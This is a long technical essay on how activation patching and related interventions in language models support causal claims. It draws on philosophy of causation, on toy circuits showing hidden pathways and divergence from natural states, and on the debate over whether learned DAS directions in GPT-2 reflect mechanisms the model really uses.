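An experimenter can, at least in principle, change a step's content without changing r, but not without changing activations, because the content exists inside the model only as a pattern of activations. Philosophers would say that the content supervenes on the activations, meaning that it can't change unless at least one of them does. Every patch on a step therefore seems to be fat-handed.

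Baumgartner and Gebharter develop a version of this problem for biology. Their target is a proposal that Carl Craver, a philosopher of neuroscience, made in 2007. Craver suggested that a part belongs to the mechanism behind some behavior if intervening on the part changes the behavior and intervening on the behavior changes the part. Their example is the Mimosa, a plant that moves when someone touches it. Cells in the plant release potassium ions and lose pressure, and then their tissue collapses. The argument goes as follows:

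1. If the potassium release is part of the mechanism, then some intervention on the plant's movement changes the release. This is half of Craver's criterion.
2. By Woodward's definition, an intervention on the movement has to cause the movement to change.
3. The movement supervenes on what happens in the cells. Anything that changes the movement therefore also changes something in the cells.
4. A whole and its parts aren't cause and effect. The movement is made up of the events in the cells, and doesn't trigger them or result from them as a separate event.
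5. The manipulation must therefore reach the movement and the cells by two different routes. Touching the plant, for example, is a common cause of both.
6. Woodward's definition doesn't allow this, since an intervention on the movement may affect the cells only through the movement.
7. No such intervention is possible, so nothing in the cells is part of the mechanism.

The conclusion is absurd, so at least one premise must be false. Some philosophers reject the claim that wholes and their parts aren't related as cause and effect, but this creates loops in which a whole and its parts instantly cause each other. *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) keeps the claim and uses fat-handed interventions to explain how the levels are related.

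A similar argument challenges the link between a step and an answer. A patch changes activations, which affect the answer. If the activations count as a separate variable from the step's content, the patch can affect the answer without going through the content. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, rejects the argument's assumption that an intervention on a higher-level variable must leave its lower-level basis unchanged. Under that requirement, no higher-level variable could cause anything. Temperature couldn't make a gas expand, for instance, because nobody can change it without changing how the molecules move.

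Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, had already argued that the usual worry rests on a mistake about what a researcher should hold fixed. As Baumgartner and Gebharter reconstruct his proposal, a manipulation may produce the effect through the target or through a variable on which the target supervenes, and a researcher testing for causation doesn't have to hold that variable fixed.

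Baumgartner and Gebharter reply that this exemption doesn't save Craver's criterion, because the movement and the potassium release would still each count as a cause of the other, which contradicts the fourth step of their argument. They therefore add the condition that X can cause Y only if it is possible to change X strictly before Y changes. Wholes and parts change together, so they fail this condition. A step and the final answer can meet it, because the model computes the step first. The condition thus allows the causal claim that matters for patching, that the step affects the answer, without treating the step as a cause of its own activations.

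Baumgartner and Gebharter also raise a problem about evidence. If changing an activation always changes the step's content, and changing the content always changes the activation, the activation may encode the content, or every manipulation may just have happened to affect both. Their solution is to keep looking for a manipulation that changes the whole without changing the proposed parts. Repeated failure to find one is evidence that the parts make up the whole, though more searching could always overturn it. For a language model, this means changing the step in many ways, such as editing the text, rephrasing it or changing different facts in the prompt. If the model starts to use a new name while the proposed activation stays the same, that activation isn't where the model stores the name, or isn't the only place.

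### Starting the process and watching the middle

Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, answer that scientists don't need to intervene on a whole to change its parts. They start a process and look at what happens between its input and its output. The running example is a roundworm that backs up when someone touches its head. Three kinds of experiment show whether a certain neuron is part of the process, and each has a counterpart in the Zorvan problem:

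| Worm | Language model |
|---|---|
| Touch the head, and record both the neuron and the movement | Make Dasko the guard in the prompt, and record both the step's activation and the answer |
| Touch the head while blocking the neuron | Make Dasko the guard, but put back the original "Melk" activation at the step |
| Stimulate the neuron without touching the head | Leave the prompt alone and patch in the "Dasko" activation |

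The donor run in the lookup experiment is the first of these, and the patch is the last. The blocking experiment, which would measure the direct effect, is missing.

Craver and colleagues add that the neuron's activity must match across the experiments in kind and amount. Touching the worm might produce bursts of firing, while an experimenter stimulates the neuron with a steady 80 pulses per second. If the worm backs up both times, that doesn't show the bursts caused the natural movement. Very strong stimulation can kill the neuron, which a light touch wouldn't do. In a model, an activation from a donor run on a nearly identical prompt should match well, whereas a steering direction at an arbitrary strength might not.

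Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that it's unclear what lying "causally between" an input and an output means. It could mean lying on a causal path from one to the other, in which case two of the three experiments would be enough and matching would be unnecessary. It could also include standing conditions. Craver and colleagues count a bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the pedal spindle in place, as part of the mechanism even though pedaling doesn't change it. But gravity and road friction are also standing conditions, and nobody would call them parts of the bicycle's mechanism. An activation that keeps a model writing in English would be like the bracket. Ablating it could ruin the answer even if it contains nothing from the step.

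The remaining reading is the most relevant to patching. A part lies between the input and the output if influence actually travels through it from one to the other. Baumgartner and Casini construct a system that passes every test, including matching, although this never happens. The system has a second route from input to output, and three background contexts:

| Context | Input affects the part? | Part affects the output? | Experiment that succeeds |
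|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No, the part is always on | Yes | Blocking the part stops the output |
| 2 | No | Yes | Stimulating the part produces the output |
| 3 | Yes | No, the output follows the other route | Starting the input activates the part, and the output occurs |

Each of the two links works in some context, but they never both work in the same one, so results from different contexts can't simply be combined.

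The lookup experiment combines contexts in this way, because the prompt and the step agree in the donor run but conflict in the patched run. A model that uses the step only when it conflicts with the prompt would produce the expected result in both runs.

Baumgartner and Casini recommend changing the input while holding the other route at its original value, in one stable context. This exposes the missing connection in their system. It can't fully solve the problem in the lookup experiment, because changing the step while holding the prompt's direct influence fixed creates the conflict. Ruling out a pathway that operates only during conflicts requires other evidence about which internal states and computations are normal for the model.

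### Which side effects are excusable

In a footnote, Craver and colleagues draw the most useful distinction for patching, between interventions that are fat-handed by accident and those that are fat-handed by necessity. The accidental kind creates a rival explanation because it changes two things that could each have affected the outcome independently. The necessary kind does not, because changing the other thing is part of changing the target. The change in the numbers that encode "Dasko" is necessary, while the change in a stored "Ulmen" is accidental.

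Taken literally, Woodward's exemption doesn't set that limit. The step's content supervenes on the whole activation, because it can't change unless some number in the activation changes. A route through the whole activation would therefore be acceptable, even though the activation also contains the stored answer. In the invented model, the exemption would then permit the change that produced the misleading flip.

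It has to cover only the part of the activation that the content needs. Baumgartner and Casini's own theory of constitution contains a suitable restriction. They define the constituents of a behavior as a minimal set of its parts, with none that could be removed, such that every cause of the behavior also changes at least one of them, no matter how many further causes researchers consider. In the invented model, c alone is enough to fix the step's content, so r is left out.

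The exemption doesn't cover a patch's side effect if the step could have had its new content without that side effect.

| Change that the patch makes | Could the step change without it? | Covered by the exemption? |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers that encode the name go from "Melk" to "Dasko" | No | Yes |
| A stored final answer goes from "Tibra" to "Ulmen" | Yes, with a donor whose answer is "Tibra" | No |
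| The activation takes on the wording or topic of the donor's prompt | Yes, with a donor that shares the recipient's wording and topic | No |

Changes in later activations don't need an exemption if they occur because the model reads the new name from the step. They are on the route from the step to the answer, so holding them fixed would block the effect the experimenter wants to measure. Side effects outside the exemption aren't always harmful. A change in wording, for instance, matters only if the answer depends on it.

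The test can be difficult to apply. Two features may occur together in every donor an experimenter tries, and a model may encode them in overlapping directions. The experimenter then can't tell whether the step's content requires both features or the search for donors was too narrow.

### One change, several ways to make it

Even a patch without any stored answer may not have a single well-defined effect. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, illustrate this with an invented example about cholesterol. Total cholesterol consists of HDL, which protects against heart disease in the example, and LDL, which causes it:

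| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

Setting someone's total cholesterol to medium could make their probability of heart disease 0.1 or 0.8, depending on whether the treatment raises HDL or LDL. In this example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, which puts the overall rate of heart disease at about 48%. The treatment could therefore greatly reduce the risk or greatly increase it. Observing people whose total is already medium doesn't help predict the effect, because about 61% of them have heart disease, which matches neither outcome.

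Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. They point out that a randomized trial wouldn't reveal the problem, because its results wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could have produced a very different number.

The instruction "change the step to Dasko" can be ambiguous in the same way, because many activations encode that name and they differ in what else they contain. In the invented yes-or-no model, setting the step's content to −1 gives a sum of −1.2 with one donor and 0.8 with another, so the answer depends on the donor. A flip rate averaged over many donors would then mostly reflect the mix of donors the experimenter happened to use.

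Ambiguity isn't always harmful, because a manipulation can have a definite effect on one outcome even if its effect on another is ambiguous. In a second version of the example, only the total matters for heart disease. The probability of heart disease is 0.1 when the total is low, 0.3 when it's medium and 0.8 when it's high, and both ways of reaching a medium total have the same effect. The choice of treatment still matters for another disease, which has a probability of 0.9 in people with high HDL and 0.2 in people with low HDL.

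An experimenter can check whether a patch's effect depends on more than the stated name by repeating the patch with several donors that share the name but differ in the order of the facts, the later facts and the final answer. If all the donors lead to the same answer, their other differences don't matter for the answer, though they might still affect how the model words its next step. If they lead to different answers, the experimenter should report the range of flip rates across types of donor, because a single average would hide the differences. Different answers would also suggest that "the name in the step" is too coarse a description of what the model uses.

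## Unnatural internal states: when they matter and when they do not

In the Zorvan problem, the patch combines a prompt in which Melk is the guard with a step in which Dasko is the guard. The model would rarely reach this combination on its own. A natural state is an internal state that the model reaches on ordinary inputs without intervention. Whether a departure from natural states is a flaw in an experiment depends on what a causal claim requires, though some researchers treat any departure as a flaw.

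### What a causal claim requires

Woodward's *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (1997) allows interventions that are physically impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the claim that the moon's gravity causes the tides. Any real process that changed the moon's pull, such as a massive object dragging the moon out of position, might also affect the tides directly. The claim is still sound, because we can use Newton's theory to work out how the tides would respond if only the moon's pull changed.

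An experimenter can find out what a model does in an unnatural internal state by patching it and running it, without a theory to predict the result. It is harder to know whether that result also applies to ordinary runs.

Woodward's answer is invariance. A relation is invariant if it continues to hold under some range of interventions. For example, a plant might grow taller by a fixed amount for each extra unit of water or fertilizer. This may be true for modest changes in either, but it won't be true for very large ones, or if someone heats the plant to 1,000°C. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, gives the example of a spring that pulls back in proportion to how far someone stretches it:

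F = −kX

Here X is the extension and k is a constant for that kind of spring. If someone stretches the spring too far, the force stops being proportional to X and the spring may break. The formula can still explain the force at an ordinary length, because it only has to hold at that length and over some range of changes from it.

Suppose the spring is in a door and never stretches by more than 2 cm in daily use. Stretching it by 3 cm puts it in an unnatural state, but if it is still elastic, the measurement gives the right value of k for daily use. Stretching it by 30 cm is also unnatural, but it might bend the metal, and the measurement would then be misleading because it would describe a damaged spring.

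A natural internal state is evidence that the relation an experimenter measured is the one that holds on ordinary runs, but causal claims do not require the state to be natural. In a natural state, the model is by definition running its ordinary computation. The further a patch moves the model from such states, the more the experimenter has to extrapolate. When a patched state is unnatural, other evidence can compensate, such as the same relation holding across many donors, layers and prompts.

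A patch can also look natural without being safe. The lookup patch copies a whole activation that the model computed in the donor run, so the copied vector is natural by itself, but its combination with the recipient's prompt is not. The closest natural counterpart would be a run in which the model misread the prompt and wrote the wrong name. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane kept only runs with correct answers, which would exclude most such runs.

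### How patches leave the natural range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that exchanging numbers between natural activations can create an unnatural one. Suppose each activation has two coordinates, and the natural activations for some class fill a disc with center c and radius r. Take two of them, c + u and c + v. Build a patched activation from the first coordinate of c + u and the second coordinate of c + v. Its distance from the center is

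√(u₁² + v₂²)

If u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r), both original points are on the edge of the disc. The patched point combines coordinates that each occur naturally but never together, and it lies r√2 from the centre, about 41% further out than either original.

The same thing can happen with any shape in which the coordinates don't vary independently. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid it. Grant and colleagues conclude that enough exchanges will always produce divergence for other shapes, but this doesn't establish how common divergence is. If both points are drawn uniformly at random from the disc, the chance that an exchange leaves the disc is 1/2 − 4/π², or about 9.5%. If the natural points lie only on the disc's edge, almost every exchange produces a point off the edge.

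The argument also applies to the lookup patch, with token positions in place of coordinates. The natural pairs of prompt and step are (Melk, Melk) and (Dasko, Dasko), and swapping only the step produces (Melk, Dasko).

Grant and colleagues then measured divergence in language models for three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations of two groups.
- A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers often replace the original activation with its reconstruction.
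- Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a search for directions in activation space whose exchange between runs changes the output as a hypothesis predicts.

Grant and colleagues compared the altered activations with the natural ones they were meant to resemble, using the earth mover's distance. This is the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between comparable natural samples. They say that this doesn't make the methods or their conclusions wrong. The lookup experiment simply copied a whole activation, which none of the three methods does, so these measurements don't show how far that patch diverges.

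### Divergence that doesn't matter

The easiest case is a change that later computation ignores. If the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and v is a direction for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

For example, a layer that reads only the sum of two numbers is unaffected if a patch adds 5 to one and subtracts 5 from the other, however strange the new pair is. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries the change past that layer, so every later layer must be unaffected too. Grant and colleagues call the set of such changes the behavioral null-space. They define it relative to a chosen set of states because a change might affect later layers in some states but not in others.

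Even then, the change is harmless only for some claims. In the example, the sum stays the same but each number's contribution changes, so a researcher measuring those contributions would get the wrong result.

Unusual combinations can be harmless as well. Suppose a model stores the size of a quantity in one direction, and later layers use only the sign of the value in a second direction. Large quantities might produce the pair (10, 5), and small ones (1, 1). Patching the second value from a small quantity into a run with a large one gives (10, 1), which never occurs naturally. The answer stays the same because 1 and 5 are both positive, so the unnatural pair doesn't undermine the claim that the second direction affects the answer through its sign.

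### A circuit with two kinds of flip

Grant and colleagues call a divergence pernicious if it misleads a researcher about the model's natural mechanism. A divergence can do this by activating a hidden pathway, a computation that is inactive on ordinary inputs but affects the output under an intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in biology, in which a gene complex does nothing until a researcher disables another, whose function it then takes over. Hidden pathways can also create effects, rather than hide them as this backup does.

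Grant and colleagues show this with a small circuit. It receives four numbers and passes them to three units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ + 0.5x₄ − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, x₂ − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

The score is the sum of the three units. A positive score means class A, and a score of 0 means class B. Only four states are natural, two for each class. The average class-A state minus the average class-B state is [0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5], and the patch adds this vector to a class-B state to turn it into class A.

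| State | Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | [1, 0, 1, 0] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A2 | [0, 1, 1, 0] | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B1 | [0, 0, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B2 | [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Patched B1 | [0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5] | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| Patched B2 | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5] | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| Midpoint of A1 and A2 | [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

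The patch flips both class-B states. In patched B1, the whole score comes from unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states. The circuit never uses this unit to recognize class A, but a researcher who saw only the flip might conclude that the patch had recreated the way the circuit normally does so.

Grant and colleagues say that the patch crosses the decision boundary only by activating such a pathway. This is true of B1 but not of B2. Patched B2 crosses the boundary through unit 1, which A1 also uses. Its three units have exactly the same values as in A1, so any later layer would receive the same input from both.

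However, unit 1 exceeds its threshold in patched B2 only because x₄ is 0.5, and x₄ is 0 in both class-A states. The patch therefore works through an ordinary unit but partly for an unusual reason. Whether this matters depends on whether the researcher's claim is about the unit or the inputs that activate it.

### Why averages are a poor standard

As a check, Grant and colleagues move patched B1 and patched B2 to the nearest point between A1 and A2, which for both is the midpoint, [0.5, 0.5, 1, 0]. The midpoint's score is 0, so the flip disappears. They take this as confirmation that the divergence caused the flip.

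But the midpoint isn't a natural state either, because the circuit never reaches it. The circuit also classifies it as B, even though it classifies both endpoints as A. Every point on the line between the endpoints has the form [t, 1 − t, 1, 0]. Unit 1 is active when t is above 0.5 and unit 2 is active when t is below 0.5, so the midpoint is the only point on the line that the circuit doesn't classify as A. If a patch stops working after this projection, the cause may be the midpoint more than the patch.

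An average of natural states can thus be a poor example of what it averages. Distance doesn't distinguish the patches here either. Patched B1 and patched B2 are both 0.5 from the midpoint and about 0.87 from A1 and A2, but only one flips through a hidden pathway. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) found that in real language models, distance to the nearest natural activations was a poor guide to which successful patches had worked through a planted hidden pathway.

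The problem with straight lines between averages also occurs outside toy circuits. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes activations in a language model that lie along a curve as the mean of a target distribution goes from 300 to 700. Moving an activation in a straight line from one group's average to another's made the model's predictions fit the intended distribution badly, while moving it along the curve kept them much closer. A smaller patch is therefore not necessarily more natural, because the halfway point between two activations on the curve can be off it.

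### Influences that normally cancel

A misleading flip doesn't require a silent unit. In another example from Grant and colleagues, the answer depends on the sign of

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄

On natural inputs, h₁ and h₂ vary but always equal each other, so they cancel and only h₃ and h₄ determine the answer. Let the recipient's activation be [1, 1, 1, 1], which gives y = 1, and the donor's be [3, 3, −1, −1], which gives y = −1. Copying only h₂ produces [1, 3, 1, 1], and y becomes −1. The patch passes the flip-to-target test even though h₂ makes no difference to the answer on natural inputs.

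Grant and colleagues consider such exact cancellation unlikely in practical models, because the network would need pairs of weights that mirror each other. Cancellation is easier to imagine in written reasoning. If a model compared a step with the prompt, the result would be zero on every run without a mistake, and patching the step would make it nonzero. This is one way a model could come to use a step only when it conflicts with the prompt.

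### Changes that appear only in another context

Sometimes a patch gives the expected answer in every case a researcher tries and a different one elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioral change. To construct one, they give the circuit a third class, C, and a number v₄ that depends on the context:

score A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3

score B = 0.25

score C = unit 3 + v₄ − 1

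The highest score wins, and A wins ties with B.

| v₄ | A1 | B1 | Patched B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | B | A |
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 1.5 | C | C | C |

Patched B1 switches to class C once v₄ passes 0.75. Grant and colleagues put the natural threshold at 1, where the score for C becomes positive. But that score must also exceed B's score of 0.25, so no unpatched state reaches class C until v₄ passes 1.25. Anyone who tested the patch only at v₄ = 0.5 would see a flip from B to A and have no reason to suspect a problem.

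Nobody can test every context, but Grant and colleagues recommend that researchers report any divergence that affects later layers and try the same intervention in varied contexts. For a patch on a reasoning step, researchers could reword the final question, put more text between the step and the answer, or check the intermediate steps as well as the answer. If the model followed "Dasko" with only one wording of the question, a high flip rate for that wording would be weak evidence about lookups in general.

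### Checks on naturalness

Grant and colleagues also suggest a test of whether a divergence is harmless:

1. Move the patched state to the nearest point in the region around similar natural states.
2. Take the difference, v, between the patched state and that point.
3. Add v to many natural states and record the largest change in the output.
4. Call the divergence harmless if this change is below a chosen limit.

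The result can be hard to interpret, as the circuit shows. For patched B1, v lowers x₄ by 0.5, and for patched B2 it raises x₄ by 0.5. Adding these differences to the four natural states changes the score by at most 0.5 and 0.25 respectively, so any limit below 0.25 flags both patches. If a researcher compares classes instead of scores, adding the difference from patched B1 never changes a natural state's class, but adding the one from patched B2 moves B2 into class A. The test would then pass the flip through the hidden unit and fail the flip through the ordinary one. Grant and colleagues caution that the procedure is approximate and assumes that harmless divergence and behavioral null-space are the same.

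Other researchers have turned naturalness into simpler scores. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's responses. The library measures a patched activation's distance from the average of natural activations, adjusted for how much they vary in each direction, and flags distances above 2. It then labels the divergence pernicious if the patch's effect is at least 10% of the original difference between the runs. This rule counts a large effect against a patch, regardless of what the researcher wants to claim. The rule would also give patched B1 and patched B2 the same label if both exceeded the distance limit.

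The limit of 2 looks doubtful because it would flag nearly every activation unless the library rescales the distance. For normally distributed activations with d numbers, the average squared distance on this scale is d, so a natural activation with 4,000 numbers would typically be about 63 away from the mean activation. *reward-lens* also cites Grant and colleagues for the claim that a non-trivial fraction of large patching effects are spurious, but they didn't estimate such a fraction, and their pernicious examples are all synthetic.

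*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) defends its interventions on Gemma 3 by arguing that the altered activations were natural. They had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals, so they pointed in almost the same direction, and their lengths were 91% to 110% of the originals. The paper describes both measures as well within the natural variation. However, the middle 90% of natural pairs had similarities between 0.997 and 1.000, so a value just above 0.99 would be unusual. If nearly all natural activations are this similar, the information that distinguishes them must be in small differences that barely affect cosine similarity.

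The paper's other argument is better. Interventions at different token positions moved the activations by similar amounts, but only those at one position had the effect. If general damage to the model had caused the effect, interventions at the other positions should have produced it too. The argument doesn't exclude a hidden pathway that reads from that position alone.

### Training interventions to stay closer to natural states

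Researchers can train an intervention to produce more natural states instead of testing patched states afterwards. Satchel Grant introduced the counterfactual latent loss in *Model Alignment Search* (2025), which presents a method for comparing two neural networks by transferring information between them. The loss was first used for cases where researchers can't intervene in one of the networks, as might happen with a biological brain.

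The loss needs an example of what the patched activation should look like. If a patch should produce an activation with the values u and w for two variables, the researcher collects natural activations with those values and averages them. Let h* be this average and ĥ the patched activation. Then

loss = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½cos(ĥ, h*)

The first term of the loss penalizes distance from the average, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Grant and colleagues added this loss to the usual DAS training objective, which rewards only the predicted output. In a Llama-based model with about 7 billion parameters, giving the new loss a small weight reduced divergence without lowering the share of interventions that produced the predicted output.

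They also trained alignments with a modified loss alone, applied only to the directions that DAS identifies as causal. In a synthetic task with ten classes, this reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.9%, compared with 99.7% for ordinary DAS. The modified loss also did better when they trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Across 30 training runs, divergence explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the unfamiliar classes. But those runs used only three kinds of training, so another difference between the three could explain part of the relationship.

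The method has the same weakness as the projection. If a researcher averages A1 and A2 as two examples of class A, the result is their midpoint, which the circuit classifies as B. Adding the behavioral objective would discourage that outcome, but the two objectives would then conflict. Separating A1 from A2 before averaging would avoid the problem, but the researcher would need to know in advance that they work differently.

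Suitable examples can also be hard to find. Grant and colleagues generated new inputs for the 7-billion-parameter model because its task used continuous values and few activations in the existing dataset had the required combinations. For the lookup patch, an exact example would be an ordinary run in which the prompt names Melk but the step names Dasko, and a model that rarely makes mistakes produces few such runs.

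Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the loss reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee there are no hidden pathways. They tested the modified version only in simple synthetic settings.

### Harm depends on the claim

The same patched state can support one claim and defeat another, as the circuit shows:

| Claim | Patched B1 | Patched B2 |
|---|---|---|
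| Adding the vector changes the answer to A | True | True |
| The flip uses a unit that is active in natural class-A states | False | True |
| The unit becomes active for the same reason as in those states | False | False |

The claim that the vector changes the answer is about control. Someone who only wants to change the output can accept an unnatural state, as long as the effect holds in the contexts where they will use it. Dormant changes are still a problem for them, but it doesn't matter if the vector works through an unfamiliar unit.

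Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a similar gap between control and mechanism in two language models. They gave each model a prompt with scrambled examples of a task, then tried to restore the correct behavior by adding, at one layer, a vector derived from correct prompts. In Qwen, which had to convert verbs from present to past tense, the vector was 77 times as large as the typical natural difference between the two prompts' activations. In Llama, which had to translate from English to Spanish, it was 26 times as large. The vector produced 54% of the effect of copying in the correct activations at that layer and every later one in Qwen, and 82% in Llama.

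If the vectors worked by recreating the model's natural state at the chosen layer, copying the real activation there should also have worked, but it produced less than 2% of the reference effect. A vector of natural size did little better. These results show that an intervention can control an answer without recreating the state that normally leads to it. Shih and colleagues chose tasks and layers where steering was strong, so the figures don't measure how common this is.

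Showing that a patched step controls the answer isn't enough to show that the model normally depends on that step. The computation that turns the patched "Dasko" into "Ulmen" must also be the one that turns an ordinary "Melk" into "Tibra". Patching creates an unnatural combination of prompt and step. This doesn't undermine the dependence claim if the conflict between them has no effect on the model, but it does if the conflict is what causes the model to use the step.

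## Right answers by routes the model does not normally use: the experiments

Researchers have also activated hidden pathways in real language models. How easily this happens depends on how they choose what to copy. The lookup patch copies a whole activation, while a narrower patch copies only the activation's value along one direction, which researchers usually find with a trained search such as DAS. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed that patching such a direction can change the answer as predicted even if the model never uses that direction. The first version of the paper, from 2023, started a dispute that is still going on.

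### How a patch along one direction can mislead

Let h be the recipient's activation, h′ the donor's, and v a direction of length 1. A patch along v gives the recipient the donor's value along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v alone:

patched activation = h + ((h′ − h)·v) v

This can change the answer only if the two runs differ along v and later layers respond to v. A direction that the model really uses has both properties, but a direction can also get them from two unrelated sources. Suppose the runs differ along a direction n that later layers ignore. Suppose also that a direction m, perpendicular to n, is dormant: both runs have the same value along it, but later layers would respond if that value changed. Now patch along a mixture of the two:

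v = n cos α + m sin α

The runs don't differ along m, so (h′ − h)·v is just cos α times their difference along n. The patch therefore moves the activation along m by

sin α cos α × (h′ − h)·n

Patching n or m alone would have no effect. Patching the mixture uses the difference along n to push the activation along m. The push is largest when the mixture is at 45° to both n and m, where it is half the difference along n.

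Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output. Neurons 1 and 3 both equal x, neuron 2 is always 0, and the output is neuron 3 minus twice neuron 2. The network thus ignores neuron 1, and neuron 2 is dormant. If x is 1 in the recipient run and 5 in the donor run, the possible patches are:

| What the patch copies | Neurons 1, 2, 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
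| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The whole activation | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The mixed direction (neuron 1 up, neuron 2 down) | 3, −2, 1 | 5 |
| Everything except the mixed direction | 3, 2, 5 | 1 |

The mixed direction produces the donor's answer while neuron 3, which normally determines the output, stays at 1. Patching the whole activation can't activate neuron 2, because that neuron is also 0 in the donor run.

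### A signal in a layer that hardly uses it

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). Given a sentence that introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that encode whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 that use this signal to avoid that name. If a patch copies the signal from a prompt that lists the names in the opposite order, the model should give "John" a higher probability than "Mary".

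They used DAS to search for the signal in the residual stream after layer 8, which carries the signal, and in the hidden neurons of layer 8's MLP, which plays little part in the task. They measured how much each patch reduced the logit lead of "Mary" over "John". A reduction above 100% means "John" has the higher logit on average.

| What the patch copies | Reduction in the lead | Prompts where the preference flips |
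|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of that direction that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of that direction that the later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The learned direction in the MLP loses most of its effect without its ignored part, and copying the whole MLP activation slightly increases the lead of "Mary". In a further test, a direction was trained in an MLP with random weights, and its effect was added to the output of the real MLP. This reduced the lead even more. Random weights can't have learned anything about names, so a search for a direction can succeed because of where the MLP is in the network rather than what it computes.

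Makelov and colleagues expect such directions wherever an unused MLP lies between two components that communicate through the residual stream, though their argument is informal. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of its activity therefore never reach its output, and some of them probably carry the signal. The MLP can also write in almost any direction, including the one the later heads read.

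They recommend searching in the residual stream instead, because no earlier signal can bypass a patch there through a connection that skips the layer. This is safer but doesn't rule out dormant directions, since the toy network's three neurons are also a complete bottleneck and one of them is dormant.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) agree that these directions exist and expect them to be common. They object to the word "illusion" because the directions are facts about a network's geometry. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS, co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 version of the paper it criticizes.

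Wu and colleagues' main technical argument is that removing the ignored part of a direction can make a genuine direction score poorly. In the toy network, neuron 3 is the genuine direction, but the output depends on a single combination of neurons 2 and 3, so most of neuron 3's direction counts as ignored. Patching only the rest moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the mixed direction, which is misleading, so the test ranks it above the genuine one.

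If the remaining part were rescaled to length 1, as in Makelov and colleagues' code, the output would be 5 for both the genuine direction and the mixed one. Wu and colleagues are therefore wrong that rescaling would make the genuine direction look even worse, but the test can't separate these two directions with or without it. The test did separate the two learned directions in GPT-2, and the evidence from random weights doesn't depend on the test.

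They also object to the experiments. GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these prompts right, so they see a 4.2% flip rate as a failure to find any structure. A large reduction in the lead may also mean little. If "Mary" has a probability of 50.5% and "John" 49.5%, a change to 50.25% and 49.75% halves the lead without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues reply that four heads write the signal, so we shouldn't expect any single component to flip many answers. But a researcher who required answers to flip to the target would have rejected the MLP direction anyway.

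That doesn't apply to Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, in which a learned direction did change how GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, answered factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Wu and colleagues have a better objection to this experiment, which is that it trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that only has to turn one particular answer into another needn't represent anything general. Makelov and colleagues themselves say the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

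Wu and colleagues are right that it doesn't matter for a claim about control whether a direction was dormant, but it does matter for a claim about dependence, because that claim is about what the model uses in ordinary runs.

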